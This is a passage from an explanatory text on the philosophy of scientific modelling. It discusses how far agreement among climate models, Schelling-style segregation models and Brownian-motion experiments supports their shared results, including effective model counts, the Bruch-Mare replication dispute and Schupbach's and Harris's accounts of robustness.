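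Both imaginary models could still be right that greenhouse gases cause warming, so Lloyd's conclusion about the cause may hold even if the models poorly predict how much warming to expect. *Robustness of climate models* similarly argues that she and Parker were discussing different kinds of robustness. It holds that any confidence in the projections should come from causally consistent models, not from agreement among diverse ones. Dethier reports an apparent consensus that agreement provides little confirmation of claims about the future climate, but attributes this to the limits of agreement and expects other ways of using the models to be more informative. Winsberg has defended agreement as a way to rule out rival explanations.

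### Counting the effective models

Scientists can find each climate model's errors by comparing its output with observations, and then measure how similar the models' errors are. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, did this for 24 models from the third round of CMIP. They compared simulations of the average climate of 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and surface temperature. For each quantity, they mapped where each model's values were too high or too low, and then calculated how closely the models' maps resembled one another.

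One of their methods turns these correlations into an effective number of models. It is equivalent to

effective number = M² / (sum of all squared correlations)

where M is the actual number of models. The sum includes each model's correlation with itself, which is 1, and counts every other pair twice. If no two models' errors are related, the sum is M and the effective number is also M. If all the models make identical errors, the sum is M² and the effective number is 1. For three models, two of them identical and the third unrelated to either, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5, and the effective number is 9/5, or 1.8.

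The 24 models amounted to about 7.5 effective models by this method and about 9 by another. Pennell and Reichler first removed from each map the part that resembled the average error of all the models. When they left that part in, the first method gave only three or four effective models. The second method's result hardly changed, because its calculation already subtracts the shared error. For rainfall, even the least typical model's errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the average error.

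The lower figure is more relevant to whether all the models could be wrong together, since it includes the errors they share. It may overstate the problem, though, because a fault in the observations would look like an error in every model. Both figures are based on errors in simulating the average climate of a recent period. Models might have similar errors there and different errors in their response to more carbon dioxide, or the reverse.

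Even so, scientists who count 24 models when there are effectively 7.5 will understate their uncertainty. The usual margin of error for an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent results, so the margin they report will be too narrow by a factor of √(24/7.5), or about 1.8. Averaging also does not remove an error that all the models share. Pennell and Reichler also estimated that one more model would add only 1 to 1.5 per cent to the information in the ensemble, compared with about 4 per cent if the models were independent.

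Shared ancestry explains some of the similarity. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by their simulated temperature and rainfall and found strong similarities between models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, Kuma and colleagues (2023) traced the history of the models' code and identified 12 main families. The three largest make up about 70 per cent of the ensemble from CMIP's sixth round, according to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024). But Pennell and Reichler also found similarities between models from different centres, so keeping one model from each family would not remove all the dependence.

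The meaning of such a count is also unclear. Annan (2017) complains that climate scientists often mention independence but rarely define it, and proposes starting from the statistical definition. Harris (2021), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, questions the purpose of the search for independence. She argues that it assumes, without defence, that a consensus deserves more confidence the more the models in the ensemble differ.

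Lloyd's criticism applies to Pennell and Reichler's measure if anyone reads it as a measure of evidence. The correlations depend on where a model goes wrong, but not on how badly. A model with large, haphazard errors would resemble no other model and raise the effective number of models. Low dependence is valuable only among models that are reasonably good, so Lloyd is right to ask for separate evidence for each one. High dependence is easier to interpret, because it is a reason not to count the models as separate pieces of evidence.

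### How past projections turned out

A model may match past temperatures because someone tuned it to them. Old projections are a better test, because nobody could have tuned a model from 1975 to the temperatures of 2015. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global average temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2001, with what happened after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest.

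Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little. But a projection can fail because its makers wrongly guessed future emissions, which depend on economies and governments. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much the temperature changed for a given change in forcing. Their measure, which they call the implied transient climate response, is

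3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing from human causes)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. The invented figures below show why both tests were needed.

| | Change in forcing (W/m²) | Warming (°C) | Implied response (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Model A | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Model B | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Model A projects too much warming only because its makers overestimated the forcing. Model B projects the right amount because its response is too strong and its forcing too weak, and these errors cancel.

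On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Several had missed the observed warming because of their forcing, as Model A does. Four projections from 1970 to 1975 resemble Model B. They matched the observed warming, although their implied responses were at the high end of the observed range or, in one case, above it. They probably overestimated the response because they did not account for the time the oceans take to warm. They also left out every influence on the climate except carbon dioxide, and this omission kept the forcing low.

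RealClimate (2019), a blog written by climate scientists, concluded from the study that current models are probably getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". The second test gives this some support, but the early projections are a reason not to infer it from accurate temperatures alone. The 17 projections are also not all independent, since five come from two papers. A projection counted as consistent if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its difference from observations included zero, which is more likely when the uncertainty is large. Hausfather and colleagues therefore left a newer set of projections, from 2007, out of their main count.

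The record is still much better evidence than anything available for the Volterra principle or for Krugman's regions. The projections gave amounts as well as a direction, and they could have been badly wrong. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a figure in its 2021 report, repeats the comparison for some of these projections. If the same physics produces both past and future warming in a model, evidence for that physics from past warming also supports the model's projections of future warming, which nobody can test yet. Lehtinen treats this indirect kind of confirmation formally in *Allocating confirmation*.

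### A shared error and a shift in sensitivity

Global averages can hide errors about where warming happens. Since about 1980, the surface of the eastern tropical Pacific has warmed little and in places has cooled, while the west has warmed. Most climate models produce at least as much warming in the east as in the west. Natural swings in the Pacific may explain part of the mismatch, but climate scientists still disagree about how much. If the models respond wrongly to greenhouse gases, then they agreed on a mistake that observations exposed. Models of group selection may also have agreed on a mistake until Wade's experiments with beetles exposed it.

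The pattern affects warming well beyond the Pacific. Cool water in the east favours low clouds, which reflect sunlight. If the east starts to warm faster, there may be fewer of these clouds, and the planet may warm more for each watt of forcing than it has so far.

Climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles and the climate then settles, had a higher average and a wider range in the sixth round of CMIP than in the fifth. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* notes that researchers attribute the higher average to clouds that amplify warming more strongly, and offers an explanation for the wider range. Among the older models, those with stronger amplification from clouds tended to have a weaker forcing from carbon dioxide, so the differences partly cancelled. Among the newer ones, this relationship disappeared or slightly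 reversed. If this explanation is right, the older models agreed more closely partly because their differences happened to offset each other, and scientists who took that agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been too confident.

An average over the newest models would have counted each submitted model equally, including close relatives that treat clouds similarly. Kuma and colleagues found that giving less weight to models with many relatives partly reconciles the two rounds' sensitivities. So some of the apparent change reflects which families contributed the most models rather than a discovery about the climate.

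The IPCC's 2021 report estimated climate sensitivity from the warming measured since the nineteenth century, evidence about ancient climates, and studies of individual processes such as cloud formation, rather than from a simple average of the models. It gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and some of the newest models fell well above that range. The IPCC could set aside the models' average because it had other evidence about the same quantity.

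If a theorist's models all yield the same result but have never been tested against measurements, she has no independent estimate that could reveal a shared bias, and no errors to compare to work out how many separate models she really has. She also has no record of how often models like hers are right, so she has to set the likelihoods in Bayes' rule by judgement. Climate scientists have such a record for global average temperature over a few decades. They would need another one for rainfall in a particular region, because a model can get the global temperature right and still put the rain in the wrong place.

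## Segregation models and minimal models: when a shared result explains

Segregation models are supposed to explain why American cities were segregated by race, a fact known long before anyone modelled it. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, introduced the checkerboard model, in which mild preferences about neighbours lead to segregation, and later modellers got similar results from many variants. Because real cities also had other causes of segregation, this is a good case for examining the step from showing that the models' shared core assumptions imply segregation to concluding that they explain why it happened.

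### Pennies and nickels on a board

Schelling scattered two groups of counters at random over a grid of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stood for a resident, whose neighbours were the occupants of the eight surrounding squares. Residents wanted at least half of their neighbours to come from their own group, and any who lacked this moved to the nearest empty square where they would have it. He did this by hand, and readers can repeat it with pennies and nickels.

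At the start, about half of the average resident's neighbours were from the same group, and 43 of the 138 residents wanted to move. By the time everyone was content, that share had risen to about four fifths. Around 40 per cent of residents had no neighbours from the other group, compared with about 10 per cent at the start. When Schelling moved the residents in a different order, the groups separated further.

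Each move can set off others. If residents want at least half their neighbours to be from their own group, a resident with four out of eight is content. When one of those four leaves and the square stays empty, the share drops to three out of seven, or 43 per cent, and this resident wants to leave too. If residents wanted only a third, three of the four would have to leave before this resident wanted to move, because two out of six is still enough. Schelling found that segregation was slight when residents demanded about a third and striking when they demanded half.

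The core assumptions of Schelling's model are that people care which group their neighbours belong to and that each move changes the neighbourhood for others. The board and the rule about the nearest empty square are auxiliary assumptions. Schelling varied several of these. When he put 70 residents in a single line, they sorted themselves into six blocks. Larger neighbourhoods reduced segregation, at least when demands were moderate and the groups were about equal in size.

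He also changed the preferences. In one version, residents wanted three neighbours out of eight from their own group and did not mind how many came from the other. On average, about three quarters of their neighbours ended up being from their own group, and 38 per cent of residents had no neighbours from the other, so the board looked much as it had when everyone demanded half. Ibraimovic and Hess (2013) draw a similar distinction for real households, which may react to a neighbourhood's changing mix because they dislike being a minority, even if they are not strongly averse to other groups.

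This robustness is a reason to expect segregation in many places where people care about their neighbours. But if several motives lead to the same map, nobody can tell from the map alone which one produced it. Schelling made the same point about his own results. He also left organised discrimination and income differences out of the model, and did not claim that either mattered less than individual choice.

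### An error in the code

Residents on the board respond only to whether the share of neighbours like themselves meets a threshold. Those who demand half are as unhappy with 45 per cent as with none, and as happy with 55 per cent as with 100. Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, asked whether segregation would still follow if people responded to each small change in the mix.

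They simulated a city of 250,000 dwellings, 15 per cent of them empty, with two groups of equal size. At each step, the program picks a resident, who either stays put or moves to a vacant home. The probability of choosing home j is

P(j) = e^(βF(xⱼ)) / Σ e^(βF(xₖ))

where xⱼ is the share of neighbours at home j who belong to the resident's own group, F(xⱼ) is how attractive that share is, and the sum runs over all the homes on offer. The number β sets how much this attraction weighs against chance. At β = 0 all homes are equally likely, and when β is very large the resident always picks the most attractive one. For a threshold at one half, F is 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For a gradual preference, F is simply x.

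Bruch and Mare measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of one group that would have to change districts for every district to have the same mix. The simulated city became highly segregated when preferences had a threshold, but the index levelled off at around 0.1 when preferences were gradual. They attributed the difference to what happens after a few people move, by chance, into an area where their group is scarce. If preferences are gradual, the area becomes slightly more attractive to others in that group, and some of them follow. If preferences have a threshold, a few arrivals make no difference to anyone.

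They then examined surveys from Detroit, Los Angeles and Boston and found no sign of a threshold in people's answers. They concluded that racial preferences alone might not account for the high segregation of American cities. Their paper won a prize for the best article in the *American Journal of Sociology* over a two-year period.

Its main result was wrong. When van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, tried to replicate the simulation, gradual preferences also led to segregation unless β was very low. They had two programmers write the program separately, in different languages, and the versions gave identical results. This is a sound use of agreement because, as Wimsatt argued about derivations, two people are unlikely to make the same slip. But both programmers might have misread the published description, so van de Rijt and colleagues also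 checked a much simpler model mathematically.

In that model there are only two neighbourhoods, and each group starts with one to itself. Everybody chooses again in every round. If m is the share of each group living in its original neighbourhood, then with gradual preferences the share in the next round is

e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1−m)))

The table shows m, in per cent, for two values of β. The threshold columns come from the same choice rule, with F equal to 1 or 0.

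| Round | Gradual, β = 1 | Threshold, β = 1 | Gradual, β = 3 | Threshold, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 73 | 73 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 61 | 73 | 94 | 95 |
| 3 | 56 | 73 | 93 | 95 |
| In the long run | 50 | 73 | 93 | 95 |

At β = 1, more than a quarter of each group crosses over in the first round. This makes the two neighbourhoods more alike, so people with gradual preferences have less reason to choose one over the other, and the mixing continues until it is complete. At β = 3, so few people cross over that the process stops almost at once. The dividing line is β = 2, because near an even mix each round multiplies any small imbalance by β/2.

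Bruch and Mare had plotted gradual preferences only at β = 1 and stated that values up to 55 gave similar results. In their 2008 reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, they acknowledged an error in their code. They accepted that gradual preferences produce segregation if strong enough, and that those in the Detroit survey are strong enough. They still held that the shape of the preferences matters, because a threshold produces more segregation than a gradual preference when both are weak.

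When both kinds of preference are strong, van de Rijt and colleagues found more segregation with gradual preferences than with threshold ones. Bruch and Mare attributed the difference to the simulations ending after a million steps. Gradual preferences segregate a city faster, but in longer runs the threshold city steadily caught up. The two-neighbourhood model supports their explanation, because gradual preferences never produce more long-run segregation in it than a threshold does, whatever the value of β.

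The two sides also disagreed about what chance represents in the model. At β = 1, a resident choosing between a satisfactory home and an unsatisfactory one picks the unsatisfactory one 27 per cent of the time. Van de Rijt and colleagues compared this to throwing darts at a map. Bruch and Mare replied that chance stands for everything the analyst has not measured, such as air quality or distance to the beach. But a family that moves somewhere for the beach will want to stay near it, whereas the simulated residents draw a fresh random number each time they reconsider. Van de Rijt and colleagues therefore seem right that these random draws aren't a good model of people's other reasons for choosing a home. Because the draws don't last, neither side tested whether lasting reasons, such as wanting to live near the beach, could keep a neighbourhood mixed.

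Van de Rijt and colleagues also made a more surprising claim, which held up less well. They simulated residents who most wanted an even mix, and found that even these residents segregated if their preferences were gradual and chance played little part. The residents liked an area less the further it was from an even mix, and slightly preferred living entirely among their own group to living entirely among the other. The team reported that the result disappears as this last preference shrinks towards zero. Bruch and Mare objected that it also depends on preferences peaking sharply at exactly half. Black respondents in Detroit were content with a wide range of mixed neighbourhoods, and when Bruch and Mare gave both groups those preferences, the index stayed near 0.1.

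The theorem that remains robust is that a city will segregate if people prefer their own group and rarely act against that preference, whether the preference is sharp or gradual. Schelling's rules had built in the condition that people rarely act against their preference.

### Preferences and discrimination in real cities

The Detroit interviewers showed people drawings of neighbourhoods with different racial mixes and asked whether they would move in. In 1976, according to Bruch and Mare, about 71 per cent of white respondents would move into an area that was 7 per cent black. Half would move into one that was 21 per cent black, and only 16 per cent into one that was 57 per cent black. By 1992, the share willing to move into a 57 per cent black area had risen to about 28 per cent. Almost all black respondents strongly preferred areas where neither group had an overwhelming majority.

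White Detroiters had stronger preferences than the residents in Schelling's model. Schelling's residents were happy with a neighbourhood that was half and half, whereas half of white Detroiters in 1976 would not have moved into one that was a fifth black. In the corrected simulations, the index became very high if both groups had the white respondents' preferences. So even if preferences did segregate Detroit, Schelling's surprising result that mild preferences are enough may explain little of that segregation.

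The simulations may also exaggerate how strongly people felt. Van de Rijt and colleagues report the formula they found in the original program for white residents in 1976. It makes a white resident more than 100,000 times as likely to choose a given home where 7 per cent of the neighbours are black as one where 57 per cent are. In the survey, the share willing to move into the first kind of area was less than five times the share willing to move into the second. People can find a home acceptable and still choose a better one, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they are far enough apart to raise doubts about the formula.

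Another way to study preferences is to look at where people live. In *An Equilibrium Model of Sorting in an Urban Housing Market*, Bayer, McMillan and Rueben used detailed Census records of where San Francisco Bay Area households lived and worked to estimate what those households wanted. But a family's address may show only where it could get a home. *Methodological Issues in the Analysis of Residential Preferences and Residential Mobility* (2024) points out that researchers can also use residential choices to study how discrimination, low income or lack of information limits people.

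These limits can produce segregation by themselves. Banks that refuse mortgages to black buyers keep them out of an area whatever its residents prefer. Income can have a similar effect if white households are richer on average, because poorer buyers can't afford some areas. Bruch and Mare suggest that income and preferences together may segregate a city more than either would alone.

They also describe the observation that led Schelling to his model. Every neighbourhood in Chicago that was between 25 and 75 per cent nonwhite in 1940 was entirely nonwhite by 1950. This fits the model well, but like Volterra's fishery statistics it is weak evidence, because the modeller knew about it beforehand. It also fits a rival explanation. For most of the 1940s, American courts still enforced agreements between homeowners not to sell to black buyers. If white families left a mixed area while such agreements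 kept black families out of other areas, the mixed area would probably have become black even if the remaining white residents had not cared who their neighbours were.

One way to separate the two causes is to compare house prices. If white residents act together to keep black buyers out, black buyers must compete for too few homes and will pay more than white buyers for similar ones. If white residents simply prefer white neighbours, they will pay extra to live near them. The economists David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jacob Vigdor made this comparison in *The Rise and Decline of the American Ghetto* (1999). They concluded that collective exclusion produced segregation in the mid-twentieth century, and that by 1990 white households' willingness to pay more for white areas had replaced it as the cause.

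Prices are indirect evidence, since homes differ in ways that records miss. But if this conclusion is right, Schelling's mechanism was not the main cause of segregation in the decade that prompted his model and became more important later, although the derivation was equally robust in both periods. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online note, denies that the model has anything to do with the origins of American racial segregation. That may be nearly true of the origins, but preferences could still have helped to keep cities segregated afterwards.

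### What a family of models provides

Sugden used Schelling's board as one of his main examples of a credible world. On his view, the board is a city the modeller has made up, rather than a simplified Chicago. We reason from it to real cities by induction, much as we might reason from cities we have visited to one we haven't. The more credible the model is as an account of what could have been true, the more confident we can be in that inference.

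Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that a city laid out on a checkerboard is not credible at all. In real cities, for example, people live above one another. The board resembles a city only in some ways, so its credibility depends on whether the differences affect the result. Schelling claimed without proof that the shape of the board and the starting positions do not affect the result, and later work has partly supported him. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen conclude that Sugden's judgements of similarity already rely on robustness.

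They compare using a model to multiplying three-digit numbers on paper. Writing the numbers down adds no information, but it lets people reach conclusions they could not reach in their heads. Similarly, a model contains nothing beyond its assumptions, but it can help people see what follows from them.

This better explains why anyone should take the board seriously, but it still leaves a gap between the model and the explanation of a particular city. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen note that models often describe tendencies, which other factors can block. The difficulty may have been different in Chicago, where white residents may well have had the tendency that the model describes, but legal agreements kept the groups apart before it could have much effect.

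Many philosophers therefore treat the model as a how-possibly explanation. Aydinonat (2007), in *Models, conjectures and exploration*, calls it a partial potential explanation, valuable because it improves our chances of explaining particular cases. *What are General Models About* also argues that the model is valuable for the possible explanation it offers, not for information about how real cities became segregated.

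In 2010 the philosopher Patrick Forber distinguished two kinds of how-possibly explanation. One shows what could happen in an idealised system, and the other shows what could have happened in a particular case, given what we know about it. Schelling's board provides the first kind. Adding the Detroit survey gives something close to the second, because it shows that people there had preferences that could have segregated the city, but neither kind of explanation shows that those preferences did segregate it.

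Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2011), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, argue that the contribution of such models is clearer when we consider a cluster of them together, as part of a menu of possible explanations. They distinguish causal mechanism schemes, which describe a general type of process, from causal scenarios, which describe how something came about in a particular case. "People move away from areas where their group is scarce, which makes it scarcer" is a scheme. A scenario for one district of Detroit would include who left, when they left, and who could buy their homes.

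This fits the result of the exchange over the code, which removed the claim that only a threshold can segregate a city and added a condition about chance.

### Explaining by showing that details don't matter

In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued that a highly idealised "minimal model" can explain real behaviour even if it has little in common with the real system, as long as someone can show that the differences are irrelevant.

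For example, the total of a hundred dice and the number of heads in a hundred coin tosses both follow a bell-shaped curve, although dice and coins are very different. Mathematicians explain this by proving that when we add up many independent quantities, none of which varies too wildly, the details of each one hardly affect the shape of the curve. Batterman and Rice's main example was a model of a fluid in which particles hop around a grid. Real molecules don't move this way, but the model reproduces the flow of real fluids. Physicists can show why with a technique called renormalisation, which averages over larger and larger regions until the differences between the systems disappear. Batterman and Rice hold that this demonstration provides the explanation.

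Marc Lange objected that belonging to the same class is a symmetrical relation. If the model explains the fluid because both belong to a class in which the details don't matter, then the fluid should explain the model equally well, and nobody thinks it does. He also argued that their account risks becoming the view they rejected, that a model explains because it shares features with its target.

The second objection is especially strong for segregation. Suppose someone proved that every city in a certain class becomes segregated, whatever its layout and the exact shape of its residents' preferences. Räz proved something similar for predators and prey. To apply the proof to Detroit, we would have to show that Detroit belongs to the class. For example, we might have to show that its residents cared about their neighbours' race, which is part of Schelling's core. We might also have to show that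 buyers of either group could move into any area they could afford, which discrimination makes false. With such a proof, we might not need to worry about the checkerboard, but we would still have to find out what happened in Detroit.

In 2019 Rice rejected an assumption behind most defences of robustness since Levins, that idealised models generally divide into true parts that explain and false parts that do no harm. The dispute over the code gives him some support. The same gradual preference leads to complete mixing when β is 1 and to near-complete separation when it is 3, so we can't say what the preference contributes without also saying how much chance there is. Bruch and Mare themselves insisted that the shape of a preference and the role of chance interact. But even if we can't credit a fixed share of the result to the core assumption that people care who their neighbours are, we can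 still ask whether that assumption is true, as the interviewers in Detroit did.

Chiara Lisciandra and Johannes Korbmacher argued in 2021 that models of the same system can contradict one another and still jointly provide coherent information about it. One person can't have both a threshold and a gradual preference, so at least one of the two simulations must misdescribe that person. Both still imply that strong enough preferences lead to segregation, and this may be true even if both misdescribe everyone. The result applies to a city only if its residents have such preferences and are free to act on them.

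### Evidence about a particular city

To show that the possible explanation is the actual one, researchers need evidence that would have been different if another cause had been responsible. Preferences, discrimination and income can all produce the same map of a segregated city, so the map can't show which was responsible. House prices are better evidence, because which group pays more should depend on whether the cause is exclusion or preference. The order of events can also help, since under Schelling's mechanism white families should leave faster as their share of an area falls, even when nobody pressures them to sell. Researchers can test for discrimination more directly by sending black and white applicants with the same income to ask about the same vacant home.

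Changing a suspected cause is usually the strongest test of whether it matters, but here it can mislead. Schelling considered two groups whose members will live in an area as long as their own group makes up at least a quarter of it. An area that starts out evenly mixed stays mixed, but if the groups start out completely separate, they stay separate, because nobody wants to be the first to move into an area where their own group is absent. Suppose discrimination separates the groups and a law then ends the discrimination. Where people live may hardly change, and an observer might conclude that discrimination had never mattered. Discrimination would still explain how the city became segregated, while preferences would explain why it stayed that way.

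The two questions therefore need different evidence. To explain how segregation began, historians can check whether areas were mixed before sellers and lenders started excluding black buyers, and how quickly those areas changed afterwards. To explain why it persists, researchers need to know what happens now when enough families from the other group move into an area together that none has to be the first.

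## 2018 to 2025: agreement as a way to rule out rival explanations

House prices can help us tell whether exclusion or preference explains segregation, because the two should affect prices differently. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), the philosopher Jonah Schupbach argued that robustness analysis also helps us choose between rival explanations. On his account, finding a result again supports a hypothesis if a rival that hasn't yet been ruled out would have led us to expect a different result. He applied this account to models as well as experiments, but Harris argued in 2025 that it fails for many of the most important models.

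### Why Schupbach gave up independence

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of a wildflower, *Clarkia pulchella*, jiggling in water. He first suspected that this pollen's unusual size and shape caused the motion, but other pollens moved too, as did every mineral he could powder finely enough, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued. In 1905 Einstein explained it by the random collisions of molecules in the liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited the long series of experiments as evidence for this explanation.

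On most accounts, such a series is convincing because the experiments are independent. In an earlier paper, *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach checked three versions of this idea against Brown's case and rejected them all. The simplest version requires that learning one result not change how strongly we expect another. But anyone who has seen dust move in water will more strongly expect it to move in ethanol, because the two experiments are otherwise almost identical.

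Wimsatt required only that the experiments be independent in how they might mislead us. Yet experiments with pollen and with minerals could both mislead us for the same reason, such as the way the experimenter suspended the particles in water. Lloyd proposed that each result should support the hypothesis equally strongly whether or not we know the other. This fails too, because once we have seen several kinds of pollen move, seeing another kind move adds little support.

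Schupbach sees no reason to think that Perrin's case would have been stronger if the experiments had been less dependent, which counts against the reply that partial independence is enough and more is better. The minerals were worth trying because they had never been alive. Keeping the rest of the apparatus the same did no harm and probably helped, since if Brown had also changed the liquid and the motion had stopped, he would not have known which change had stopped it.

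The philosopher Paul Horwich had proposed in 1982 that varied evidence is valuable because it eliminates rival hypotheses. But he compared whole bodies of evidence and assumed that scientists have a complete list of hypotheses, only one of which can be true. Schupbach wanted an account of what each new result adds that also allowed for explanations nobody has thought of.

### Five conditions

Let H be the hypothesis that molecules in the liquid cause the motion, and H′ the rival that a vital force in living matter causes it. Schupbach's conditions for a new experiment to support H are, in words:

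1. **Past detections.** Experimenters have already found the result, in this case with pollen.
2. **Success.** H explains what they found, but so does H′.
3. **Competition.** We have reason to accept at most one of the two, either because they contradict each other or because accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain.
4. **Discrimination.** There is another experiment in which H strongly leads us to expect the result, and H′ strongly leads us to expect its absence. Powdered minerals provide one, since they contain molecules' surroundings but no life.
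5. **New detection.** The result appears again, and the minerals move.

To put this in symbols, he used a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains some evidence E, which he had developed with Jan Sprenger:

ε(E, H) = [P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)] / [P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)]

It runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if H makes E certain, and 0 if H makes no difference to E. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the separate detections of the result, the conditions become:

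| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Past detections | E = R₁ and R₂ and … and Rₙ₋₁ |
| Success | ε(E, H) > 0 and ε(E, H′) > 0 |
| Competition | P(H and H′) = 0, or ε(E, H given H′) ≤ 0 |
| Discrimination | ε(Rₙ, H given E) ≈ 1 and ε(not-Rₙ, H′ given E) ≈ 1 |
| New detection | Rₙ |

Suppose a physicist has seen only pollen move. She gives H a probability of 0.3, H′ a probability of 0.5, and all other explanations together 0.2 (the numbers are invented). She then tests minerals, which will certainly move if H is true and certainly won't if H′ is true. She thinks there is an even chance that they will move if the explanation is something else. The probability that they move is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. If they move, the probability of H′ drops to zero and the probability of H rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If she had tested another pollen instead, and every explanation had led her to expect it to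 move, the probability of H would have stayed at 0.3.

More generally, if H makes the new result almost certain, the new probability of H is its old probability divided by the result's prior probability. A plausible rival that predicts failure lowers the result's prior probability, so ruling out that rival raises the probability of H more.

The conditions guarantee that H gains support, but the discrimination condition already includes this conclusion, because ε(Rₙ, H given E) is by definition positive exactly when Rₙ makes H more probable. The account is more useful as advice about which experiment to do next.

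It also doesn't favour H alone. Removing a rival makes every surviving explanation more probable, so in the example the "something else" category rises from 0.2 to 0.25. The rival also has to be a stronger claim than it first seems. If molecules and a vital force both moved the pollen, minerals would still move, so H′ predicts motionless minerals only if it is the claim that life is the *sole* cause.

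### Artefacts as rivals

Schupbach thought the same reasoning applied to the Volterra principle. A critic might say that poison helps the prey in a model only because the model's prey can't hide from predators. If a modeller lets the prey hide and the poison still helps them, that rules out the critic's explanation. For models, then, the typical rival explanation is that the result is an artefact of some assumption A.

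The philosopher Eric Winsberg adopted this account for climate science in his 2018 book *Philosophy and Climate Science*, which includes a chapter called *Robustness*. In an example that Harris quotes, a simulation puts climate sensitivity above 2°C. The simulation's large grid boxes might be responsible, so the modeller halves their size, and then halves it again. If the result is still above 2°C, box size becomes a much less probable explanation. The treatment of clouds might still be responsible, so the modeller tries a different treatment.

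But "the result is an artefact of A" can mean two things. It may mean that no model without A yields the result, in which case one model that yields it without A refutes the claim. Or it may mean only that A produced the result in the first model. That could still be true after the second model agrees, because the assumption that replaces A might be a different mistake that produces the same result. Only the first meaning leads us to expect that the second model won't yield the result, so only that meaning fits the discrimination condition.

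According to Lusk's review of *Philosophy and Climate Science*, Winsberg thought Parker was mostly right that large collections of climate models lack the variety needed to satisfy these conditions. But he also thought Lloyd was right that models can support a hypothesis in combination with other evidence, as they do for the lower limit on climate sensitivity. In *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, Winsberg (2021) applies the explanatory account to both kinds of agreement.

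### What a fact about the world can't explain

Harris accepts that the five conditions fit Brownian motion but argues that models are different. If molecules in water cause the motion, that explains what Brown saw. But suppose two models of an epidemic both imply that some intervention will wipe out the disease. Even if the intervention does work in the real world, that doesn't explain why it works in the models.

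To supply an explanation, H must also include a claim about the models. Harris suggests that H should include the claims that the intervention works and that both models are adequate, meaning that they would indicate success if and only if the intervention succeeds. Such additions are normal, since a person's weight explains the number on a bathroom scale only if the scale is working. Schupbach had made a similar point in passing, writing that the Volterra principle and a model's accuracy together explain the model's behaviour.

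Harris also requires that the models be adequate "not by mere luck". A model might correctly predict a drug's concentration in the blood while wrongly assuming that the liver, rather than the kidneys, processes the drug. If this kind of luck were enough, H would be an arbitrary pair of claims, and support for one would not support the other.

The rival is easier to state. It says that the first model yields the result only because of an assumption A₁, so the second model, which has A₂ instead, will not. The problem comes when A₁ and A₂ contradict each other, as two treatments of clouds may do:

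- A scientist may think that the treatment of clouds matters. She must then believe that at most one of the models can be adequate without luck, so for her H has a probability of zero.
- She may think that it doesn't matter. Then both models can be adequate, but she must already expect them to agree, and there is no rival for the second model to remove.

Harris argues that on either view, something the five conditions require is missing. She thinks this excludes every case in which models make incompatible assumptions about the target and the modeller wants to confirm that their shared result is true of the target. O'Loughlin's earlier criticism was milder. As Harris summarises it, Winsberg's simple example could work in principle, but real climate models differ in too many ways at once for anyone to isolate the rival explanation that their agreement rules out.

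### Witnesses in two rooms

Harris illustrates the problem with a murder investigation. Exactly one person in Room A saw the murder, and the others can only guess or lie. The investigator questions two people, and both name the same suspect. "Both of them saw it" would explain their agreement, but she knows it is false, so Schupbach's account has no suitable hypothesis H.

Yet the agreement is evidence. Suppose there are four people in the room and five equally likely suspects. The witness tells the truth, and the other three people guess at random. Each suspect starts with a 20 per cent probability of guilt. If the first person names one of them, his probability rises to 40 per cent, and it rises to 60, 80 and then 100 per cent as the other three name him too. Each answer makes it more likely that the real witness is among those who have named him. The investigator doesn't need to explain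 why the people agree, because she already knows that three of the four agree by chance.

Harris suggests that an ensemble of climate models might provide support in the same way, but she acknowledges Parker's 2011 point that the ensemble may not cover the serious uncertainties. Similarly, if nobody in the room saw the murder, the probability that the suspect is guilty stays at 20 per cent even when four people's guesses match.

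In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. The first answer may be informative, but a second can't add anything to it. Schupbach's account doesn't apply here either, since no rival explanation predicts disagreement, but it overlooks no support because the second answer provides none.

### An investigator who doesn't know which room she is in

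Scientists often don't know whether a difference between models matters. Harris compares them to an investigator who doesn't know which room she is in. In Room A the hypothesis H is impossible, and in Room B every rival to H is impossible. She must be in one of the two rooms, so Harris concludes that Schupbach's account can't help her.

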